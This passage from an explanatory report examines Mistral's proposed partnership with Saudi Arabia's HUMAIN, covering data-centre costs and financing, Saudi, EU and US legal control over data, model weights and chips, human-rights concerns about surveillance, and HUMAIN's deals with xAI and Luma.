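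Inference is easier to divide between buildings than training. The Riyadh bank's assistant runs on sets of four chips, and each set can handle customers' questions without exchanging data with the others. The service has to run around the clock, because an outage that would delay a training team by an afternoon would leave the bank's customers without answers. It also needs spare chips for busy periods such as payday.

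Control of customers' records is a better reason to run the assistant in Saudi Arabia than speed, which companies often cite to justify local inference. Riyadh is about 4,700 km from Paris, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a question and its answer spend at least 47 milliseconds in transit. Real networks might take twice that. A customer waiting several seconds for a written answer would not notice, but a tenth of a second is more of a nuisance on the telephone because it adds to the other delays in every exchange.

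Inference is also the more likely use for Mistral, because it mentions "local compute needs" and Microsoft is paying for much larger capacity in Europe. Localization falls between inference and training a new flagship model. If the bank wants to tune a model on its own conversations, and those have to stay in the kingdom, Mistral or HUMAIN has to do that training in Saudi Arabia, but it takes far fewer chips than training a flagship.

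Under the October plan, 14 MW holds about 6,000 B300 chips, or about 430 per megawatt, which makes 107 sets of four. Mistral could begin serving Saudi customers with a megawatt or two, which HUMAIN could probably provide in 2027 even though it has also promised capacity to xAI, Luma and Amazon. Training a successor to Large 4 would take at least the 10 MW that Large 4 needed, and likely much more. That is at least half of the 20 MW that HUMAIN's cloud business expects next summer, so Mistral would probably have to wait until 2028 for the MIS expansion or Oxagon. By then, Mistral hopes to have 200 MW of its own.

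### What €300 million would buy

This example uses €300 million, a sum in the announced range, to show what that much money means in data centres. It is not an estimate of the deal.

The building cost comes from the MIS contract. In its exchange filing, MIS disclosed only that the contract was worth more than 689% of its 2025 revenue, not the price. That revenue was 1.272 billion riyals, so the contract is worth at least 8.76 billion riyals, or $2.34 billion. *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026) also gives the $2.34 billion figure.

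Al-Eqtisadiah's August report gives 689% of revenue as the total after HUMAIN added 200 MW to an existing 50 MW, so the figure covers all 250 MW. The work orders are consistent with this. The first, for 50 MW, is worth 148% of revenue, and the third and fourth are worth 135% each. One order at 148% and four at 135% add up to 688%, almost exactly the total, so the expansion probably consists of four 50 MW orders. Dividing the total by 200 MW instead of 250 MW would overstate the cost per megawatt by a quarter.

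The value includes VAT, as Al-Eqtisadiah noted in *"إم آي إس" توقع عقدا مع "سدايا" بـ 64.6 مليون ريال* (2026). Without the 15% tax, which a business can usually reclaim, the contract comes to about $2.03 billion, or $8.1 million per megawatt.

That price almost certainly excludes the chips. Reports of the filing list design, procurement and construction but don't specify whether procurement includes processors, and the sum is too small to cover them. Mistral's loan for its 13,800 processors in France was $830 million, or about $60,000 each. At 430 chips per megawatt, the chips alone would cost about $26 million per megawatt, three times the MIS price.

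Other Saudi projects cost about as much to build. MEED estimates the Al-Saad contract at $1 billion for 100 MW, or $10 million per megawatt. According to Zawya, MIS is adding 72 MW for a Saudi data centre fund at about $800 million, or $11 million per megawatt. EnterpriseAM's *Al Moammar snags Humain data center contract* puts a third MIS project at 1.95 to 2.5 billion riyals for 64 MW, or between $8 million and $10 million per megawatt.

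The last two assumptions are an exchange rate of $1.17 to the euro, which makes €300 million about $350 million, and a rental price of $4 per chip per hour. The $4 is a round number chosen for the example, not a price quoted by HUMAIN or anyone else.

| Use of €300 million | Cost assumed | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| A building with power and cooling, no chips | $8.1 million per MW | 43 MW |
| The same building filled with chips | $34 million per MW | 10 MW, with about 4,400 chips |
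| Rented chips | $4 per chip-hour | 88 million chip-hours |

The 88 million chip-hours would be enough to run 10,000 chips for a year, a cluster the size of the one that trained Large 4 for about two years and seven months, or 2,500 of the bank's four-chip sets for a year. If the real price were $8, each of these amounts would halve.

Mistral could get more than twice as much computing for the same money by building as by renting. The 4,400 chips it could buy would supply about 190 million chip-hours over five years. But Mistral would also have to pay for electricity, repairs and staff, and building would be better value only if customers kept the chips busy for most of the five years. Mistral has no announced Saudi customers, so renting a small amount first seems much more sensible.

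The calculation is rough, and the cost of chips is the least certain part. At Mensch's own estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, €300 million would pay for only 7 MW. Under either estimate, the sum would buy a complete data centre about as large as the single cluster in France that trained Large 4, which is a small fraction of the 1.9 GW target.

### Who pays for the building

PIF has paid for most of HUMAIN's growth so far and now wants its companies to rely less on state money. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF had said this explicitly, and that HUMAIN's plan to go public was as much about funding discipline as about making money from the company. Amin wants to list HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis cautioned that a listing then would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead.

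Of HUMAIN's three nearer sources of money, the firmest is Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash, though the MIS contract alone would use up most of that. HUMAIN also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors for more data centres, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cites.

The third source is Infra, which signed two loan agreements with HUMAIN on 8 November for up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). They follow the non-binding January framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, so a little over half of that amount is now a signed credit line. According to Nexithon Technologies, up to $293 million is for chips with a load of about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. HUMAIN and Infra have not disclosed the interest rate, the length of the loans or how much HUMAIN has drawn.

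HUMAIN is thus borrowing to connect forty times as much capacity to the grid as it is borrowing to fill with chips. Building the connection first makes sense, because substations take years to build and chips lose value while they wait for power. But if customers are slow to come, the state will own an expensive grid connection with little attached to it. At the density of HUMAIN's B300 plan, the chip loan comes to about $27,000 per chip, less than half of what Mistral seems to have paid in France. HUMAIN would have to find the rest elsewhere, unless it gets its chips much more cheaply.

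Aramco's cash, the Infra loans and the planned fund total about $5.8 billion, far less than the targets would require. At the $34 million per megawatt in the example above, $5.8 billion would pay for about 170 MW, including chips. Reaching 1.9 GW would cost about $65 billion, and 3 GW about $100 billion. HUMAIN would need much less if customers brought their own chips, as large ones often do, and PIF may put in more. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia as a whole will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if companies deliver about half of the capacity they have announced.

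Infra's data centre loan programme requires customers to have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or to be in advanced negotiations for it, when the loan closes. The preliminary agreement with Nebius would cover exactly half of the 100 MW at Oxagon. Mistral's exploratory commitment would hardly count towards that threshold, and even a firm order for 2 MW of inference would make little difference to a 100 MW site.

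HUMAIN also plans to bring in customers through a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more. Amin said the fund would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to establish a workforce in the kingdom. If the fund bought shares in Mistral, Mistral would probably have to turn its interest in HUMAIN's capacity into a commitment. There is no sign of such an investment so far.

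### The war and the data centres

In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS site damaged it. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage. Hancock notes that these were the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt the data centres of a major American technology company.

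HUMAIN told Bloomberg around the start of September that its timeline was still on track despite the war. Outsiders could not check this because the targets were for 2030 and 2034, and a company seeking investors would be unlikely to admit to delays. The contracts are better evidence. HUMAIN enlarged the MIS project to five times its original size almost six months after the strikes, and MEED reported another construction award in Riyadh in October (*Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal*, 2026). El Chmouri and Sazonov describe projects continuing elsewhere in the Gulf too, including a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first tests of the schedule come in 2027, when the first MIS data centre and the American customer's 50 MW are due.

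Some of HUMAIN's sites are more exposed than others. Dammam is on the Gulf coast opposite Bahrain, while Oxagon is on the Red Sea, more than 1,000 km from Riyadh. Sites this far apart would help HUMAIN keep a service running if it lost one, but Oxagon will not open before late 2027.

The strikes also show a drawback of keeping everything inside one country. AWS could protect its customers by moving their work abroad, but if the Riyadh bank's records had to stay in the kingdom, it would need a second set of chips at another Saudi site. If the bank held the model's weights, it could keep a copy at both sites and restart the assistant without Mistral's help. A reserve set of four chips would cost about $140,000 a year at the assumed $4 per chip per hour. A bank would probably be willing to pay that, but a full reserve for a service that fills 20 MW would take up another 20 MW that HUMAIN could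 otherwise sell.

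## Who has legal power over the data, the models and the chips

If the Riyadh bank goes ahead, it will tune Mistral Large 4 on past conversations with customers and run the adapted model on American chips that it rents in a HUMAIN data centre. Saudi law governs the records and the building, European and French law governs Mistral, and American export law still applies to the chips after they reach Riyadh.

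### The bank's records

Saudi Arabia has fully enforced its Personal Data Protection Law since September 2024. SDAIA, the agency that started the ALLaM project, supervises compliance. Under the law, the bank is the controller, meaning it decides how to use the records. HUMAIN would be a processor working on the bank's instructions, but the bank would remain responsible for what happens to the records. After a harmful breach, the bank has 72 hours to notify SDAIA. Fines can reach 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or double that for a repeat offence.

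The bank also needs a legal ground for tuning the model on those conversations, because it collected them to sort out late transfers and lost cards. It could remove names and account numbers first, but a customer's description of a dispute with a named employer may still identify both the customer and the employer.

The data protection law lets the bank store records abroad if the transfer meets certain conditions, such as using standard contract clauses. The central bank, SAMA, is stricter. Under its 2017 Cyber Security Framework, banks should in principle use cloud services located in Saudi Arabia, and they need SAMA's explicit approval to use any located elsewhere. A bank's contract with a cloud provider must also bar the provider from using the data for its own purposes, and must let the bank audit the provider and take its data when it leaves. SAMA has added to its rules since, but if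 these terms still hold, a bank could not simply trade call recordings to HUMAIN for a lower price.

Public bodies must also classify their data on a scale from public to top secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do, and the classification limits where they may store it. Most of a private bank's records fall outside this scheme, although its records of a ministry's accounts might not. The National Cybersecurity Authority sets minimum security controls for government bodies and for companies that run critical infrastructure, which probably include any large bank. The 2018 edition of the controls required these organisations to host their information inside the kingdom, but the 2024 revision largely left location to other regulators.

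All these rules protect customers from a careless bank or a greedy host much more than from the state. The data protection law lets the bank disclose personal data without the customer's consent when a public body requests it for security purposes, to serve the public interest or to carry out another law.

Saudi Arabia has also considered letting foreign law apply inside some of its data centres. In April 2025 the communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a data embassy in the kingdom, and a Saudi provider could host foreign customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state. The draft itself granted no rights, and a final law could differ. A French insurer that stored French customers' records with HUMAIN would gain the most. The Riyadh bank would gain little, because SAMA supervises it wherever it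 keeps its records.

### What European and French law can require of Mistral

The European Union's AI Act applies to Mistral as the developer of a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, such developers have had to document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some of these duties are lighter for models released under a free and open-source licence. Large 4 probably doesn't qualify, because Mistral restricts who may sell hosting of it.

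Heavier duties apply to a model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer has to test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Large 4 is probably over this threshold. If each of the 3,800 processors used to train it performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for recent Nvidia chips, the cluster would have reached 10^25 operations in about a month.

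The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if that is more) and order it to withdraw the model from the European market. The bank's copy in Riyadh would still exist after such an order. If Mistral made an Arabic version only for Saudi customers, that version might never be on the European market.

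European privacy law could apply to the bank's project more directly. If Mistral's engineers in Paris handled the conversations to tune the model, the General Data Protection Regulation would apply to Mistral's work, even though the bank and its customers are Saudi. Mistral would have to secure the data and follow the bank's instructions, and the French privacy regulator could inspect its work. If the bank's own staff tuned the model in Riyadh, Mistral would have no such duties because it would never handle the conversations.

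France could also use export controls, though their scope is narrow. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, a government can require an export licence for surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression, even if the item is on no control list. But the regulation covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, and it generally exempts software that is already public. A card-fee assistant clearly falls outside the definition, and an ordinary speech recogniser probably does too. A private version built to pick out particular speakers from intercepted calls, the most worrying kind of voice model, might fall inside it, and France could then require a licence to export it.

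France's 2017 law on corporate vigilance makes large companies plan for human-rights risks abroad, but it applies only to those with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, and Mistral is almost certainly too small. Criminal law has no such threshold, and in 2021 French investigating judges charged former executives of Amesys with complicity in torture because the company had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. A supplier of general-purpose models would be much harder to prosecute, since prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly assisted a particular abuse.

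For the bank, the contract matters more than any of these laws. It could require Mistral to hand over the weights in a usable form, fix faults for five years and delete its own copies of the training data. Mistral and HUMAIN have not published any such terms.

### American licences for the chips

American export rules continue to apply to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States. The seller needs a licence to send it to Saudi Arabia, and the rules also cover moving it from one foreign country to another or transferring it within a country. HUMAIN therefore could not assume it was free to sell four of its chips to the bank. If the bank wanted chips for its own building, it or its supplier would probably have to get a separate American licence. Renting from a company that already has approval is easier, so the licence system steers Saudi customers towards HUMAIN.

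The US Commerce Department approved chip exports to HUMAIN on 19 November 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that HUMAIN and Abu Dhabi's G42 could each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* puts the limit at "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s, which suggests that it applies to computing power rather than the number of chips. The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not specify these requirements, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still discussing with the two companies.

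Such conditions usually cover physical security, checks on customers and reports on who uses the chips. The missing details could matter to a tenant such as the bank, because HUMAIN might have to tell BIS who its large customers are, or admit inspectors to the building where the bank's assistant runs. The Middle East Institute (2026), which favours more American computing capacity in the Gulf, called for a clear roadmap for exports to the region and raised the question of publishing these requirements.

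HUMAIN's B300 plan has about 430 chips per megawatt. At that density, the 35,000 chips the department approved would use roughly 81 MW. That is ample for Mistral's likely needs but only about 4% of HUMAIN's lower target for 2030, which is 1.9 GW. To reach that target with chips of this kind, HUMAIN would need more than 800,000, or 23 times the number approved.

The October plan with Nvidia, for about 6,000 B300s and 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, may already exceed the limit of 35,000 GB300 equivalents. It does if each B300 counts as one GB300 and each Vera Rubin chip counts as more than about 1.4, which seems likely for a faster generation. HUMAIN's own share would probably fit within the limit. The chips for the unnamed American customer that The National mentioned may need, or already have, a separate licence. No later American approval naming HUMAIN had become public by early December 2026.

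Some licensed hardware is in use. On 31 August, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported the three companies' announcement that systems built on AMD's MI355X chips were live in Saudi Arabia and serving HUMAIN's customers. This is better evidence of working capacity than HUMAIN's rental contracts, although the opening of the announcement doesn't give the capacity in megawatts. AMD is American, as are Qualcomm and Groq, the other chip suppliers that Fortune (2025) listed. Buying from all of them therefore reduces HUMAIN's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

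### Why the Emirates have easier access

BIS sorts countries into groups. Close allies such as France are in group A:5. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, a group the US government created out of concern about missile technology. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates was also in D:4 until 10 July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5.

In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS justifies the change by citing the UAE's role in the war against Iran, its investment in the United States, its own export controls and its cooperation with an American export officer stationed there. Saudi Arabia could make a similar case on defence and investment. BIS does not discuss Saudi Arabia in the rule, and the American government has not publicly explained why it treats the two countries differently. It may trust Saudi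 export controls less, or the American and Saudi governments may not have finished negotiating.

The Emirati status is also narrower than it sounds. BIS still requires licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except for government agencies and companies it has approved by name. It has approved eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and two Emirati ones, G42 and its affiliate Core42. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and the two will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then.

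So a move to A:5 would not be enough for HUMAIN. BIS excluded state-owned corporations from the approval it gave to Emirati government agencies, and under the same terms HUMAIN would have to be listed by name. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's, possibly with an American majority. Aramco has since joined PIF as the only other owner, so American investors could not hold a majority unless one of the two sells.

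### Whether a French tenant needs clearance

Mistral probably does not need its own American licence to rent chips that HUMAIN has lawfully imported. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. On that view, a French company that sends work to a Saudi data centre receives only the results of the computation, so no chip is exported to it.

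BIS narrowed this freedom on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says its new rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides such customers with significant computing power. France is not one of these places and Mistral has no Chinese parent, so neither Mistral nor the bank triggers the rule.

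They could still suffer if another of HUMAIN's customers did. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, roughly 200 to 350 Blackwell chips would reach it, drawing less than a megawatt of power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together and that the rule also covers a change of use after the chips have arrived. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

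This might apply to MiniMax, the Chinese developer of humain-m3. HUMAIN can apparently run the finished model for Saudi customers without providing computing to a Chinese company. But if MiniMax's engineers used a few hundred of HUMAIN's chips to train the next version, HUMAIN could lose access to new chips, and the bank would be unable to expand.

Mistral might still need permission in two situations. HUMAIN's unpublished conditions may require HUMAIN to report large foreign tenants or get them cleared. And if Mistral shipped its own processors from France to a rented hall in Riyadh, it would need a licence because it would be re-exporting them to a D:4 country.

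The weights are easier to move. A January 2025 US rule would have restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed that control.

### Who could stop, inspect or change the bank's system

| Part of the system | Who could stop it | Who could inspect it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | The bank; Saudi regulators, by ordering the bank to stop using them | The bank; SAMA and SDAIA; security agencies on request; HUMAIN's staff, unless technical protection prevents it | The bank |
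| Adapted weights | The bank; HUMAIN, by cutting off the machines; Mistral, only by enforcing its contract or licence | The bank and anyone who can read its storage | The bank or whoever it hires |
| Running assistant | The bank, HUMAIN and SAMA | The bank and SAMA; HUMAIN, if it manages the software | The bank; HUMAIN, if it manages the software |
| Installed chips | HUMAIN and the Saudi government | HUMAIN; American officials, as far as the licence conditions allow | HUMAIN |
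| New chips | The American government and the manufacturer | American officials, through licence applications | The manufacturer, within American limits |
| New versions of Large 4 | Mistral | The European Commission, if Mistral sells them in the EU | Mistral |

In August Mistral and HUMAIN promised that customers could govern and improve their systems without giving up control to "an external platform". This is largely true if the external platform is Mistral. Once the bank has the weights, Mistral cannot read a conversation, raise the price of the installed version or switch it off.

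The claim is much weaker against HUMAIN and the Saudi state, since at least one of them appears in every row about the working system. The bank can limit HUMAIN's power by contract, by keeping a second copy of the weights elsewhere, and by using a feature of recent Nvidia chips that encrypts data so that the machine's operator cannot read it. But no contract can exempt the bank from a regulator's order. The same is true of banks everywhere, but this bank also rents its machines from the state, which few others do.

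American power works more slowly, through new shipments and perhaps software updates and repairs.

### The human-rights objection

A foreign supplier that runs a service on its own machines can notice abuse and cut the customer off, and journalists, courts and shareholders in its own country can press it to do so. If the customer gets the model weights and the machines, the supplier can no longer see how the model is used. This matters little if the customer is a bank answering questions about card fees, but if the customer or host is a state that punishes speech, the supplier may have been one of the few outside checks on it.

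Within days of the announcement, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York organisation that campaigns against authoritarian governments, asked in *AI for Individual Rights* whether the collaboration could strengthen Saudi surveillance and censorship. HRF gives no evidence that the companies plan any such use, and the announcement contains none. HRF bases its objection on the Saudi government's record and on what the technology can do.

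Saudi Arabia has a bad record on online speech. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over her posts on Twitter. Courts later cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. The UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found her detention arbitrary. In June 2025 the government executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser on charges of treason and terrorism. Press-freedom groups linked his 2018 arrest to an anonymous Twitter account that criticised the royal family.

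The location of data can affect how easily a government obtains it. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had looked up private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government, and had received money and a luxury watch from a Saudi official. Because an American company held the records, Saudi officials needed a corrupt insider to get them, and American prosecutors could punish him. If HUMAIN held similar records, a security agency could get them with a formal request under Saudi law.

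Saudi agencies could already demand a bank's records, whether or not the bank used AI, but nobody could read millions of chats and listen to every recorded call. The new danger in the bank's case comes mainly from models that can search them all. A language model that understands Najdi and Hijazi can search the chats for complaints about the government, and a speech recogniser that handles dialect makes the same search possible for calls. Mistral and HUMAIN plan to work on voice. They also plan to work on cybersecurity, and a model that finds flaws in a bank's app could also find them in a dissident's phone.

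HRF's position is awkward because the same newsletter praises open weights for letting people run AI privately, beyond the reach of governments. Customer control protects both a dissident running a small model on a phone and a ministry running a large one, because no outsider can watch or intervene. But Large 4 needs four data-centre chips, so the control it offers goes almost entirely to organisations.

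### Foreign access and rival suppliers

Supporters of local hosting can argue that it protects Saudi users from foreign governments. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, which gives Saudi customers of American cloud companies good reason for concern. Such a demand is harder to make of HUMAIN because it is a Saudi company, though its plans to list shares in New York could increase its exposure to American courts. The argument is strong for a company guarding trade secrets, but local hosting does not protect customers from the Saudi government.

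Another defence is that if Mistral refused, somebody else would supply the Saudi state with the same thing. The facts largely support this. Fortune reported in 2025 that Aramco and other Saudi companies openly used Chinese models such as DeepSeek. HUMAIN has its own voice system, and Cohere gives away an Arabic speech recogniser.

The defence is less convincing when its supporters add that a European supplier keeps worse ones out. HUMAIN evidently wants both kinds of supplier, since it also commissioned humain-m3 from MiniMax. Mistral would bring engineers who can adapt a model to a particular task, and they are harder to replace than a model anyone can download. If a supplier fully accepts the argument about rivals, it has no reason to refuse any buyer a competitor would serve.

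### Whether usage terms would bind

Mistral could forbid certain uses by contract. For example, it could supply HUMAIN with a voice model on condition that nobody uses it for surveillance. But if HUMAIN hosted the model for a ministry, the ministry could still use it to search intercepted calls.

Mistral would first have to find out, and it would have no logs, because the customer is paying partly to keep them from Mistral. A former employee or a rights group might tell the company, but it would then need proof, and a ministry could refuse an audit on grounds of national security.

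If Mistral had proof, it could end HUMAIN's licence and claim damages. Saudi Arabia belongs to the New York Convention, under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, but Saudi courts may refuse an award that conflicts with public policy. The ministry might never have signed anything with Mistral, so Mistral might have no claim against it. Even if Mistral won completely, it would get money and a court order, but copies of the weights would stay on Saudi machines.

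If a model is published, the ministry could avoid the contract by downloading the weights. The known limits in Large 4's public licence cover selling hosting, not how the model is used, so a ministry that ran its own copy for surveillance might not breach the licence. Restrictions on use are more effective for models that Mistral keeps private, which could include the Arabic, voice and cybersecurity models it plans with HUMAIN.

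Mistral's best means of pressure is to withhold the next version of a model or withdraw its engineers. A bank would take that threat seriously, because its model would soon fall behind its competitors' and it would have a reputation and foreign business to protect. HUMAIN would have to consider losing one of several suppliers. A security agency would have the least to fear, since a speech-recognition model that transcribes calls well enough today will work just as well in three years.

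Mistral could keep more power by running the riskiest models on its own servers, or by requiring customers to pass an independent audit before they receive each new version. A Saudi bank might accept the audit, since SAMA already expects it to open its systems to inspection. A ministry that chose the product because no foreign company could inspect its systems would probably refuse.

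## HUMAIN's deals with other foreign AI developers

HUMAIN had been making deals with foreign AI companies for more than a year before it announced one with Mistral. Some of these companies are tenants that rent computing in its data centres. Others are investees that sell it shares, suppliers that provide it with models or chips, or distributors that offer HUMAIN's own models to customers elsewhere. Several have more than one of these roles. HUMAIN receives money from tenants but spends it on shares and supplies, so a large figure attached to a "partnership" is hard to interpret without knowing who pays.

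### xAI

On 19 November 2025, at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, Elon Musk announced that his AI company xAI would develop a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, using Nvidia chips, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported. It would be xAI's first large site outside the United States. *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* (Gill, 2025) reports that the first stage is 50 MW. HUMAIN (2025) said the first cluster would have about 18,000 GB300 chips. At the power per chip in HUMAIN's later Nvidia plan, these would need roughly 42 MW, which is fairly close to the 50 MW figure.

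xAI would use the site to train and run Grok, its family of language models. The agreement also makes xAI a supplier. HUMAIN plans to offer Grok across the country and build it into HUMAIN ONE, its platform for AI agents in companies and government, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*.

HUMAIN then bought $3 billion of shares in xAI's Series E, the last funding round before Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. That is more than the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is contributing to HUMAIN this year. HUMAIN described itself as a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI, but the takeover converted its holding into shares of a much larger company. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI became about 19 million SpaceX shares, or less than 1% of the company. If HUMAIN paid the same price, its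 $3 billion became about 28 million shares, well under 1% of SpaceX.

SpaceX has since listed on the stock market. By early August, its shares had fallen to half their peak price and below the offer price, according to Fortune (2026). HUMAIN may still have made a profit because it bought before the listing. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that it had sold any shares.

The investment is complete, but the data centre is much less certain. The two companies signed a framework agreement, according to Parvathy S's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, and neither had publicly reported the start of construction by early December. SpaceX's AI business now rents out capacity in Colossus, its own data centre complex, according to Digital Watch's *Reflection secures SpaceXAI compute deal for open-source AI models*. xAI may therefore have less need for the Saudi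 site than it did, unless it wants to rent out that capacity too.

One possible sign of progress is that the unnamed American customer in HUMAIN's October plan with Nvidia is taking 50 MW, the same size as xAI's first stage. But the plan gives that customer a newer type of chip than xAI was supposed to get, and nobody has publicly connected the customer to xAI, so the matching size could easily be a coincidence.

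### Luma AI

Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video-generating models, announced its deal with HUMAIN at the same forum. HUMAIN led a $900 million funding round in the company, though Luma did not disclose how much of the money came from HUMAIN. Luma also agreed to become a customer of Project Halo, a 2 GW cluster that HUMAIN plans to build in Saudi Arabia. The two companies were already working together on HUMAIN Create, which develops models trained on Arabic and regional material for media companies and governments.

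EnterpriseAM reported that the round valued Luma at $4 billion and described Luma as Halo's anchor customer, a customer whose early commitment helps get the project built. Luma's first site would have 100 MW of capacity. A joint venture between HUMAIN and the American companies AMD and Cisco would build it using AMD's MI450 chips and Cisco's networking equipment. AMD and Cisco are minority shareholders in the venture and its exclusive suppliers.

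Luma is large enough to be the main customer for the 100 MW site, but not for all of Halo. It uses about 35 MW worldwide and expects to use 150 MW by the end of the year, according to Entarabi's *Luma AI Moves Part of Its Global Computing Infrastructure to Saudi Arabia*. If it moved all 150 MW to the kingdom, it would use 7.5% of Halo's 2 GW capacity. At the earlier estimate of $34 million per megawatt for a building with chips, all of Halo would cost about $68 billion, or seventeen times Luma's valuation.

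Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, told the broadcaster Al Arabiya that the company had started to carry out its plan to move part of its computing to Saudi Arabia. He also said that Luma and HUMAIN were working on which chips to use, although they had already named AMD's. The AMD cluster that went live in August uses the older MI355X, and neither Luma nor HUMAIN has said that Luma uses it. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that HUMAIN planned to install 13,000 AMD chips during 2026 and up to 250 MW of further capacity from 2027.

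### Investing in customers

HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has made it a rule that the company's planned venture fund will back only companies that bring computing or jobs to Saudi Arabia. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates called the approach "industrial policy in a venture wrapper".

Luma meets both conditions, since it has also planned a Riyadh office with local engineers and sales staff, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Luma AI plans to open new Saudi office to accelerate HUMAIN Create*. Some companies need no changes to meet the rule. MOZN, which sells software to combat financial crime, was already a Saudi company with more than 150 customers when HUMAIN invested in it in August 2026, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). HUMAIN and MOZN plan to sell sovereign AI to banks and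 public bodies, which HUMAIN also wants to win as customers with Mistral.

The rule is also fairly loose. Amin gave no minimum for computing or staff, so a company could presumably comply by renting a few dozen chips. HUMAIN's largest known investment, in xAI, now looks quite passive. HUMAIN invested alongside a data centre agreement, but its holding of well under 1% gives it little influence over what SpaceX builds in Saudi Arabia.

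HUMAIN's conditions could also leave it with developers that other investors turned down, because a developer that can raise money without conditions has little reason to accept them. That did not happen with Luma, whose existing American investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, put in more money in the same round.

The Luma deal shows how money HUMAIN invests can return to it under such a rule. Suppose HUMAIN supplied $500 million of the $900 million, and Luma later spent $300 million on a year's computing in Saudi Arabia. The $500 million and $300 million are hypothetical because the companies have not published the real figures.

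| Payment | From | To | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | HUMAIN | Luma | Luma shares |
| $400 million | AMD and other investors | Luma | Luma shares |
| Price of the equipment | The joint venture | AMD and Cisco | Chips and networking |
| $300 million | Luma | The joint venture | A year's computing |

HUMAIN's money returns as revenue to a venture in which HUMAIN is the main shareholder. If HUMAIN counted the venture's sales as its own, it could report $300 million of demand from a foreign customer whose cash it had supplied. Anyone considering buying HUMAIN's shares when it lists would want to know how much of its revenue comes from companies it finances.

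AMD invested in Luma, owns part of the joint venture and sells the chips. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) advised AMD on both the financing and the partnership, which suggests that AMD treated them as one transaction.

Much of the deal is not circular, though. HUMAIN keeps its Luma shares, which could become valuable. Luma also gets money from other investors and from the film studios and advertising agencies that pay to use its models. The data centre would be a physical asset that HUMAIN could rent to another customer if Luma left. The money spent on chips goes to American manufacturers, not back to HUMAIN.

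The funding round is also too small to sustain this circular financing for long. At the rough figures used earlier, 430 chips per megawatt and $4 per chip per hour, renting 100 MW would cost about $1.5 billion a year, so the entire $900 million would last about seven months. Fairly soon after the site opened, Luma would therefore have to pay with income from customers or new money from investors. If it couldn't, HUMAIN would lose an investment and a tenant at the same time, which seems a more serious problem than the flattering revenue.

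### Amazon

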